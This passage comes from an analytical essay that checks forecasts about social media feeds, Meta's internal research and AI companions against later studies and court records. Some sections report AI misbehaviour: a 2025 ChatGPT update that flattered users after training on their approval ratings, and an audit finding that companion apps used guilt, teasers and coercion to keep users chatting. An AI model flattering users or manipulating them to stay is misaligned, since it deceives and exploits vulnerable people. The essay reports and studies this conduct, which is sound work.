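The objection weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking protects people from falsehoods more than it weakens the finding about attitudes. The chronological group saw more untrustworthy material than the control group, and its attitudes still did not change. But because the study used a temporarily cleaned-up Facebook for comparison, it cannot show how much harm the ordinary one does.

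Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. The volunteers were existing Facebook users, some of them for years, and the experiment could not measure how that earlier use had already affected them. For ethical reasons, the researchers also only reduced like-minded content, although adding more might have had a larger effect.

### Later experiments on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which this limitation mattered. Without the company's involvement, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in summer 2023 on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. Those who switched it off did not change their politics, which matches the Facebook result. Those who switched it on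 moved 0.12 SD to the right on an index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

According to the researchers, X's ranking promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after switching the ranking off, so turning it off did not undo the effect of turning it on. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the team had not expected such one-directional effects. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

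Pariser expected each user to sink deeper into their own views, but X's feed pushed people who were new to it in one direction on average. His forecast seems to have overestimated the effect of Facebook's feed in 2020 and predicted the wrong kind of effect for X's in 2023.

Two other teams used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds, and both found changes in affective polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a language model to pick out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Their 1,256 participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer than in the control group after a week in which the extension moved such posts down the feed, and 2.5 degrees colder after a week with more of them. The researchers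 equate these shifts to three or more years of the long-term trend in American attitudes.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the new rankings lowered affective polarisation among 9,386 users by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

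These results contradict the Facebook experiments less than the headlines suggest. Seven of Nyhan and colleagues' eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, so a study reported as "no effect" and one reported as "reduces polarisation" can have nearly the same estimates. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people would then have a reason to write different posts. None of these experiments could measure that global effect.

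### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

The third forecast extended a common belief about social media to AI. After 2016, many people believed that false posts on Facebook had swung elections, and image and voice generators have since made falsehoods much easier to produce. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey, published in January 2024, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which he won.

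Reviews of the cases found much less than people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that content similar to the deceptive ones would have cost little to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral around the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that any had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

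These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. Research on untrustworthy sources has the same weakness. For example, UTS cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the posts they did flag. Some of the calm in 2024 may also be due to the alarming forecasts themselves, if they led election officials and companies to prepare.

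The forecast misjudged the scale of the problem in the 2024 elections, but that is weak evidence about elections from 2026 on. Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users attach corrections to posts, but these usually arrive after a post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged the system an inadequate substitute. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". The 2024 counts give a base rate for a period with more fact-checking and cruder tools.

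### From exposure to effect

All three forecasts were right about exposure. Many Egyptians did see Ghonim's page, most Facebook users do see more from their own side, and voters in New Hampshire did hear a faked Biden voice. But the forecasters assumed the predicted effects would follow. They paid too little attention to how people choose what they see, how strongly they hold political loyalties formed over decades, and how governments and companies adapt.

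AI models may have the same habit. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a case where a scientist and two OpenAI models hypothesised about the effects of changing the political mix of people's feeds for six months. The scientist hypothesised that it would make no difference to affective polarisation, while both models hypothesised that it would.

The experiment on X found a political effect, so concluding that feeds have none, as Rizoiu fears companies will, would be just as careless. Averages for Facebook are weak evidence about the most exposed 2.5% of users. About 60% of the political and social posts these users saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources.

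Some of the reasons for expecting small effects are weaker for AI companions. Removing untrustworthy sources took away about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Someone who confides in a chatbot for an hour every evening gets much more exposure, and the chatbot responds to what that person has just said. A political post also competes with television, relatives and friends who may disagree with it, whereas nobody else hears a private conversation with a companion. But many people counted as companion users in surveys use them far less than this. Forecasters should therefore expect any large effects to occur mainly among heavy users, and make separate predictions for them.

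The X experiment also suggests how to test companions. If researchers ask established users to stop for a month and find no change, they may learn little about how starting to use a companion affected those people. A companion might have changed whom they confide in, just as X's feed changed whom people followed, and the new habit could continue after they stop using it. To measure the effect of starting, researchers need to recruit people who have never used a companion and give one to a random half of them.

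Researchers also need to work quickly. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds "already historical" by the time its results were published in 2023, because Instagram had since made its feed much more algorithmic. Companies replace the models behind chatbots more often than that, so a forecast based on a trial of one companion should specify which version people used.

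## What companies predicted and what their records show

Company executives know more about their products than any commentator, and they can change a product after predicting what it will do. They also profit when the public and investors believe optimistic predictions. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the best case to study because leaks and lawsuits have exposed much of what its staff wrote to one another.

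### Zuckerberg's promises of 2012 and 2017

As Facebook prepared to sell shares to the public, its chief executive told investors in *Facebook IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012) that people who share more, even if only with close friends and family, form "a greater number of stronger relationships" and encounter more diverse perspectives. He expected governments to respond better to concerns that people raised directly, and "pro-internet" leaders to emerge in every country. He also said that Facebook made money in order to build better services, not the reverse.

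Nobody can score these predictions because they have no date or measure. But the letter also described the product, and the later record of the product is clear. Zuckerberg wanted information to travel through the "social graph", the network of people's own connections, and contrasted this with the "monolithic, top-down structure" of older media.

Zuckerberg's 2017 essay on global community, which Ingram (2017) reprinted in *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto*, was more specific. More than 100 million people, about 5% of users according to Fortune (2017), belonged to Facebook groups that the company called "very meaningful", such as groups for new parents or people with a rare disease. Zuckerberg wanted to reach one billion and said Facebook would measure its progress by meaningful groups instead of all groups. In 2019, the company put the number at more than 400 million.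 The target had no deadline, and Facebook both defined "meaningful" and did the counting.

Zuckerberg planned to reach the billion partly by improving the software that suggests groups. According to an internal presentation from 2016, quoted by the campaign group Media Matters in *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate*, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. To tell whether the software favoured extremist groups, we would need the same figure for other groups. Zuckerberg's essay notes that most people don't look for groups themselves and join because a friend invites them or Facebook suggests one. If suggestions also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, the software was not favouring extremists, although it was still bringing them members. When the presentation became public in 2020, Facebook said it had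 learned a lot since 2016.

Zuckerberg deserves credit for warning in the essay that social media rewards simplicity and at its worst "pushes us towards extremes". He worried more about this than about filter bubbles or fake news.

### The switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In December 2017, two Facebook researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, wrote on the company's blog that whether time on social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. Reading other people's posts without responding (*passive use*) tended to go with feeling worse, while exchanging messages and comments (*active use*) went with feeling better. This conclusion suited a company that wanted more interaction, but it also reflected a good deal of academic research at the time.

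The distinction between active and passive use has not held up well. Valkenburg and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 survey studies and found that most of the associations did not fit the pattern of active use improving well-being and passive use harming it. Godard and Holtzman (2024) pooled 141 studies and found mostly negligible links to well-being for both kinds of use. Active users reported more support from people online and slightly better moods, but also slightly more anxiety. The claim is best labelled "wrong size". One likely reason the distinction predicts so little is that each category mixes very different activities. A teenager arguing with a bully counts as an active user, and one watching a comedian counts as a passive user.

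Facebook acted on the distinction almost at once. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by showing more posts from friends, family and groups and fewer from businesses and news outlets. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and that the time would be more valuable. The prediction about time spent could be checked, and it appeared to go against the company's interest. Three weeks later he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

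To carry out the change, Facebook had to turn "meaningful" into numbers. For each post a user might see, the software estimates the probability of each possible response, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × its weight) + (chance of a reshare × its weight) + (chance of a long comment × its weight)

According to leaked documents, Facebook's 2018 ranking formula gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. A furious comment earned as many points as a warm one. Suppose a friend's baby photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment. Before adjustments, it scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A post meant to start a political fight has a 5% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reshare and a 4% chance of a substantial comment, so it scores 0.05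 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.35 and ranks above the photo.

Facebook's staff noticed problems with the new ranking. The Day's *Facebook keeps researching its own harms* describes the Wall Street Journal's 2021 series, the Facebook Files, which was based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. The Journal reported that comments and reshares had been falling in 2017, which gave Facebook a commercial reason for the change besides the stated one. Facebook's data scientists later wrote that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. A Polish political party told the company that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. In 2020, staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for health and political topics,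 but Zuckerberg resisted going further if it meant losing many interactions.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change had not caused them. That reply is fair, but it answers a stronger accusation than the one its staff had made. The staff memos are reasonable evidence that the new formula worsened the mix of posts, but weak evidence that it made users more hostile, particularly as researchers found no change in attitudes when Facebook replaced the ranked feed for three months in the 2020 experiments.

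### How strangers' videos replaced friends' posts

A court case has since provided figures on what became of the friends' network that Zuckerberg described in 2012. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, had accused Meta of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the case in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), largely because Meta's apps are no longer mainly used for that purpose. Friends' content now accounts for 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. The Facebook share fell by almost a quarter in two years. Most of the time on Instagram goes to Reels, short videos by strangers that software picks for each user.

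The judge names six causes. Smartphones moved conversation into group chats, and faster, cheaper mobile data made video practical everywhere. AI became much better at finding videos that suit each person. Users' friend lists filled up with people they had lost touch with. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that did not depend on friends, and people grew less willing to post in public.

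Ranking by predicted engagement links several of these causes. The software once chose among perhaps a few dozen posts by a user's friends. When Meta added millions of videos by strangers, the best of them nearly always ranked above anything the friends had posted, so they could displace friends' posts without anyone deciding that they should. Meta widened the pool to defend itself against TikTok, even though Reels carried fewer advertisements and earned less at first.

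Meta's own experiments support this account. In one, Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, and the time they spent hardly changed. In another, Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, and the users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app. According to an internal presentation, Instagram's ranking was unlikely to have caused the decline in friends' posts, because there were fewer of them to show. This does not rule out a role for the ranking, which determined what users saw instead.

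The judge concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they want. The FTC had pointed to surveys in which users asked for more from their friends, but the judge gave more weight to how they actually spent their time. That makes sense for deciding who competes with Meta, but time spent is a poor guide for predicting well-being, because people often spend longer on things than they would like. Meta also benefited from these figures, since the more it resembled TikTok and YouTube, the less it looked like a monopoly. In 2012, Zuckerberg had more to gain from describing a network of friends.

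Many early forecasts about friendship therefore fit the label "wrong target." The 2010 panel's hopes and Zuckerberg's letter were about a service that let people keep up with one another, but much of what replaced it resembles television. Some warnings from those years have the same problem, such as the worry about reading what 15 friends had for breakfast.

AI companions are changing faster than social media did. In late 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, a few months after adding a social feed. ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026 that ban romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Instagram introduced teen accounts in 2024, 12 years after Facebook bought it. A 2024 forecast about 15-year-olds and romantic chatbots would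 already need revising, at least for users who give their real age.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The Facebook Files also published slides from Instagram's research on teenagers. One from 2019 said, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, which the slide didn't mention. Most of those girls said Instagram helped or made no difference. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Meta added that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers and that none of it was designed to show cause and effect.

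These objections are correct, and they apply equally to the favourable answers. Teenagers' opinions about Instagram cannot show either that it harms body image or that it relieves loneliness. The research is most useful as a guide to what to investigate, which in this case was body image.

Meta's studies also report average effects, which can hide severe harm to a small share of users, as Joseph Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist at the University of Washington, points out in BusinessWorld. More than three billion people use Facebook, so if one in 10,000 were seriously harmed, that would be more than 300,000 people.

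In November 2019, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Instagram introduced Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts to ease the stress teenagers felt about likes. The leaked documents indicated that this did little for their well-being. Instagram still made hidden counts optional in 2021, and staff had noted that the press and parents would welcome the move. Publicly, the company said that some people had found the change beneficial and others annoying. Outsiders would have learned more had Instagram published the figures from its test.

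Project Mercury is the more serious case. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports what lawyers for US school districts say they found in Meta's documents. In the project, which dates from 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happens when people give up Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers' filing alleges that Meta then ended the work, blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about the result to the tobacco industry's conduct.

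Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts summarised by Firstpost, he said that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, as in earlier public studies. This is a real problem, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and some of their relief may come from expecting it. But if the result merely matched published work, Meta had little scientific reason to keep it private. It could also have continued the research by comparing people with different expectations.

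The filing's claims also go further than the reported result supports. The study was of people who left Facebook, not of teenage girls in particular, so it does not directly contradict the answer to Congress. "Lower feelings of loneliness" could mean a drop of 0.05 or 0.5 standard deviations. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared. Still, the episode is fairly good evidence that outsiders cannot treat a company's published research as a complete record of what it found.

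### What companies predict about companions

In an April 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said, without naming a source, that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI could help fill the gap, though it probably would not replace in-person relationships. Thirteen years earlier, he had predicted that Facebook would give people more and stronger relationships, and now he was citing a shortage of friends to argue for AI companions. Even if Facebook did not cause the shortage, this is a reason for caution, because both forecasts start from a real need and assume that the product will meet it.

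Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, said in 2023 that its chatbots would be "super, super helpful" to many lonely or depressed people. He gave no number and no way to check the claim. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, made a more careful forecast in a 2024 TED talk. She argued that companions could relieve loneliness but could also become extremely dangerous if companies built them to maximise engagement, and she proposed measuring whether users' lives improve. Because her forecast depends on what companies design companions to do, it can be tested by comparing products designed for different goals.

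A 2025 ChatGPT update provides some evidence of what happens when a company trains a model for user approval. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

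Like Facebook in 2018, OpenAI wanted something hard to measure, in its case helpful answers rather than meaningful interactions, and trained its software on something easy to count. It reversed course within days, partly because flattery is easy to spot in a screenshot. A slower drift towards dependence would be much harder to notice. OpenAI has since published estimates of how many users show signs of distress and has run a trial with MIT, so it has voluntarily disclosed some unflattering evidence.

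### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tested whether companion apps try to keep users chatting when they try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they had a language model play the user in short chats with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. They sorted the manipulative replies by type. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm.

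Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used at least one such tactic. Rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, never used one, so a companion built on a language model does not have to be clingy. The audit cannot show whether the other companies intended these tactics, because a model that has learned from fiction may imitate possessive characters without being told to.

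The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. With the most effective tactic, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as they did with the neutral reply. The multiple is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral reply. People stayed because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In the last experiment, the more coercive messages made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others.

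These were brief conversations with an unfamiliar character. The replies might work better on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year, or that person might have learned to ignore them. Still, unlike promises about loneliness, the study gives forecasters a behaviour that anyone can count again next year in the same apps. A Replika spokeswoman told Wired that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks.

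### How subscriptions, advertising and engagement targets pull

Meta has never charged for the standard versions of Facebook and Instagram, and its advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. Every extra minute that users spend on the apps is a chance to show them another advertisement. European regulators require Meta to sell versions without advertisements, but fewer than 0.01% of users have bought them.

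Replika relies mainly on subscriptions, while Character.AI sells subscriptions and also shows advertisements. Under a flat fee, extra use raises computing costs but brings in no revenue. Suppose a message costs a tenth of a cent to produce and a subscription costs $10 a month. A user who sends 100 messages a day costs the company $3 a month, and one who sends 400 costs it $12, more than the fee. The company would do best with customers who chat moderately and never cancel. Subscriptions therefore give companies less reason to encourage long sessions, but they reward companies for making it painful to leave, which may be worse for a lonely person.

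In practice, the two models overlap. Companies that sell subscriptions try to turn free users into paying ones, and investors judge young companies by how many people use the app and how often. A team with a daily-use target will favour whatever raises daily use, however the company earns its money. Replika's 31% in the goodbye study suggests that charging users does not by itself prevent clinginess.

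Advertising is also moving into chatbots. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans in the United States, and said the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI to choose the ads and posts it shows them. People reveal more by telling a chatbot about a divorce than by liking a photo. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) expects lawsuits and competition law to help against addictive design in companions, but is less sure that new legislation will. Whatever regulators do, a forecast about a companion should state the companion's business model and what the forecaster expects if that business model changes.

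### Incentives on the other side

People outside the companies also have something to gain, so it is fair to ask whether a person would have published the opposite result. Evidence that hurts whoever produced it deserves more weight. By that standard, Meta's slide on body image counts for more than its public rebuttal, though the rebuttal's facts may still be right.

The best-known critic of social media is Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. The book's website lists several papers arguing against more sceptical research, and his newsletter, After Babel, promotes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies. The newsletter's *Mountains of Evidence* says these studies help give a "firm answer" on whether social media is safe. But they became public through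 whistleblowers and lawsuits, which both favour damaging material, while Meta's own publications favour reassuring findings. Neither collection is a random sample of what Meta's researchers found, so counting the studies in either one proves little.

The newsletter's summary also overstates the evidence from one experiment, apparently Project Mercury. According to the summary, Meta's researchers concluded that social media harms mental health, but the employee quoted in the court filing wrote only that the experiment showed a causal effect on social comparison.

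Lawyers have the most direct financial stake. One Seattle firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented more than 1,000 plaintiffs in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Such firms usually take a share of what their clients win. State attorneys general, most of whom face elections, also sued. At the trial in August 2026, a lawyer for California said Meta's model was to "hook the users", according to Oman Observer's *Meta on trial over claims it addicted children to social media*. To Vima's *Meta Underreported Teen Exposure to Graphic Content, Court Hears* (2026) quotes an internal report from the same proceedings: "Teens have an addict's narrative about use." Meta's lawyer told the jury that research showed no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor well-being, and accused the states of taking studies out of context, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Meta also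 said the states were chasing an "outlandish payout", according to Good Morning America.

The trial ended when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children (The Banner, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction*, 2026). A settlement mainly shows what the two sides thought a verdict might cost. It is much weaker evidence of what Instagram does to a 14-year-old, and forecasters shouldn't count it as a scientific finding. But lawyers with a stake in the outcome forced the release of documents that no disinterested researcher could get. The FTC case also forced the release of such documents, but there a 48% rise in time spent was taken as evidence that users liked Reels, while the states in the later trial treated holding users' attention as the harm.

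Academics depend on companies for data. CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023) reports that Meta had repeatedly offered researchers little usable information, some of it flawed. The newest paper from the 2020 election project has 30 authors, of whom UTS counts 12 as current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements ran through Meta's systems. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Researchers who work without the companies are tempted to report effects, because journals and reporters give more attention to an effect than to its absence.

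Organisations that advise parents can have conflicts of interest too. The school districts allege in their filing that TikTok sponsored the National PTA, the largest American parent-teacher association, and that TikTok staff then boasted that the PTA would "do whatever we want".

News organisations compete with Meta for advertising, and many lost readers when the 2018 change moved news down the feed. Both they and the companies they cover also simplify research findings. When the first papers from the election project appeared in 2023, *Science* ran them on its cover under the headline "Wired to Split", although none of the experiments had found that Facebook's feed polarised its users. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the same papers as further evidence that the company's platforms do little to cause polarisation, but three-month experiments on established users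 could not support that claim either.

News coverage can alter the data that forecasters use. Meta regularly asks users whether Facebook is good for the world. Its executives testified in the FTC case that the answers mostly reflect news about the company, and the judge agreed, partly because the scores differ widely between countries where the app is the same. Meta had an interest in dismissing those scores, but the comparison between countries supports its claim. Answers about whether AI companions are bad for society may also reflect what respondents have read, so forecasters should prefer questions about what people did last week.

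## Surveys that follow users over time

In 1998, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that people who used the internet more at home had become lonelier. The result was unexpected, and unwelcome to their sponsors, who included Apple and Intel. By 2001, the same team had found that most of the harm was gone. Robert Kraut, who led the team with Sara Kiesler, is now a co-author of a study of Character.AI users with a result similar to the 1998 one, so the reason the earlier effect faded matters to forecasters.

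In these *longitudinal* studies, researchers question the same people at least twice. Suppose two people are equally lonely in January, and only one of them talks to a chatbot every evening. If that person is the lonelier of the two by December, loneliness in January can't explain the difference, but something else that happened during the year, such as a divorce, still could.

### The Internet Paradox

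For the HomeNet project, the Carnegie Mellon team gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection in 1995 or 1996. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories. Participants answered questions about their mood and social lives just before they went online and again in May 1997.

*Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) analysed 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, and their circles of nearby and distant friends shrank more. Their loneliness, stress and depressive symptoms also rose more. The researchers called this a paradox because people mostly went online to communicate, and communicating usually does people good.

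The effects of internet use were small. *Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace* (The New York Times, 1998) reported that an hour a week online was associated with a rise of 0.03 on a depression scale from 0 to 3 and the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66.

Dorothy Zinberg, a Harvard academic, praised the team for publishing unwelcome findings but called the study seriously flawed (Zinberg, in *Bad News From Cyberspace?*, 1998). The families were not a random sample, and the team had dropped its control group early because the people in it were bored. Without that group, nobody could tell how much the families' social circles would have shrunk anyway, as teenagers left school and friends moved away.

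The team surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports on the 208 people who completed at least two of the three surveys. Heavier use no longer predicted smaller social circles or less talk within the family, although it still predicted more stress. Loneliness rose with internet use during the first 12 to 18 months but not afterwards. Depressive symptoms rose with use in the first period and fell with greater use in the second.

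The researchers also recruited a new group of Pittsburgh-area households that had just bought a computer or a television. The 2001 account gives the group's size as 446 people, and the final article, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), gives it as 406. The researchers had planned an experiment in which half the computer buyers would receive free internet access and the other half $225. Within six months, however, 84% of the households without the free connection had gone online, compared with 94% of those with it, so the researchers gave up on the experiment and compared heavier users with lighter ones.

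This time, the results were mostly favourable. People who used the internet more reported more growth in their local social circle (β = 0.12) and their distant one (β = 0.15), and a little more time face to face with family and friends (β = 0.09). The *standardised coefficient*, β, is the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in internet use when the other factors in the analysis are equal. Heavier users also became more stressed and knew less about Pittsburgh.

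### Why the harm faded

Kraut's own explanation was that the internet had changed. He told Carnegie Mellon News, in *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), that it had become "a better place to be and live" than in 1995. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. Few of the HomeNet families' friends and relatives were online at the start, so time on the internet was often time away from them. By 1998, people could more easily use that time to write to friends and relatives.

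The families may also have got used to the internet. They were newcomers, and many had never owned a computer. Because they gained experience while the internet improved, the follow-up cannot separate the two explanations. Kiesler and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the internet changed, because the later HomeNet results resemble those of the new buyers. But the new buyers included fewer computer novices, so their results fit the other explanation equally well.

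The choice of sample may also have affected the results. The HomeNet families began with unusually strong social ties, so they had more social contact to lose when they went online. A more isolated group might have benefited from the start.

Among the new buyers, extraverts became less lonely with more internet use, while introverts became lonelier. The researchers called this a "rich get richer" pattern. The 1998 finding still held for introverts, but within three years it had proved wrong about the direction of the effect on the average user.

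### A similar study of Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. They asked about intensity of use (such as time spent and how far the chatbots had become part of daily life), companionship, and willingness to share personal matters. They measured well-being as the average of six answers about satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

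For intensity, the analysis links four quantities in a chain:

1. People who used the chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so a year later (β = 0.43).
2. More intensive use at the second survey went with less time spent with other people in person (β = −0.17).
3. More time in person went with higher well-being, among people whose well-being had been equal a year earlier (β of about 0.14).

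The size of the path through in-person contact is the product of the last two coefficients, −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. Someone whose use is one SD more intensive than another person's would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower because they spend less time with people. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The corresponding figures for companionship use and for sharing personal matters are also about −0.02.

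Use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (β = −0.03). It had only an indirect link, also −0.03, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users. A forecaster who knew only how intensively people used Character.AI in the first year should therefore have expected a difference in well-being of about 0.06 SD in the second.

By the researchers' estimates, lower in-person interaction accounts for between a quarter and a third of the small association between chatbot use and well-being. This doesn't support their statement that it "mainly explained" the link. The coefficient for intensity was −0.02 through in-person contact, and the remaining direct coefficient was larger, at −0.06. The direct coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show that it is zero.

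A more basic problem is that the team asked about time in person only at the second survey, in the same questionnaire as the later measures of chatbot use and well-being. It therefore could not observe whether anyone's time with other people had fallen. The data are consistent with chatbots crowding out friends, but also with people turning to chatbots after losing friends. To test the effect of timing, the researchers replaced later use with simulated values closer to use at the first survey. The association with well-being stayed negative but shrank, which suggests that much of it comes from answers people gave at the same time.

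The results are also in doubt because only 37% of the original participants returned, mainly because about 60% had stopped using Prolific. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being. If happy heavy users drop out, the heavy users who remain are less happy on average. The researchers adjusted for this by modelling who came back and by comparing people with similar starting scores, but neither method can show how the missing people fared during the year. Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, but the first figure includes everyone and the second only those who returned.

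Whether displacement does harm also depends on what the chatbot replaces. When Kiesler and Kraut's new buyers went online in 1998, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. An evening with a Character.AI character may likewise replace an evening of YouTube, which the analysis leaves out. People were also talking less before companions became common. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that audio recordings from 22 studies suggest people spoke about 338 fewer words a day with each passing year between 2005 and 2019. Some of the in-person contact that companion users lose would therefore have been lost without them.

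### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

More frequent surveys give a better chance of finding out whether using chatbots for company predicts later loneliness, or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the results of surveying more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, which ranged from asking for advice on life decisions to seeking company.

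Four surveys let researchers check whether people who feel lonelier in one survey use chatbots more four months later, and whether people who use chatbots more feel lonelier four months later.

When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, they found that isolation predicted more chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted more isolation, which would make a vicious circle. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change. Her explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the result. A single question also picks up more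 random variation than a longer scale. On this evidence, it is well supported that lonely people seek out chatbots, and possible that chatbots then make them lonelier.

Results for older people point the other way. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* follows 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 through four surveys between 2011 and 2022. Its analysis separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, so someone who is always lonely and always online does not count as evidence that the internet causes loneliness. Social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (β = −0.07), and loneliness did not predict later internet use. The number of people participants were often in touch with did not explain this link, so the study supported neither displacement nor its simple opposite, in which the internet helps by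 adding contacts.

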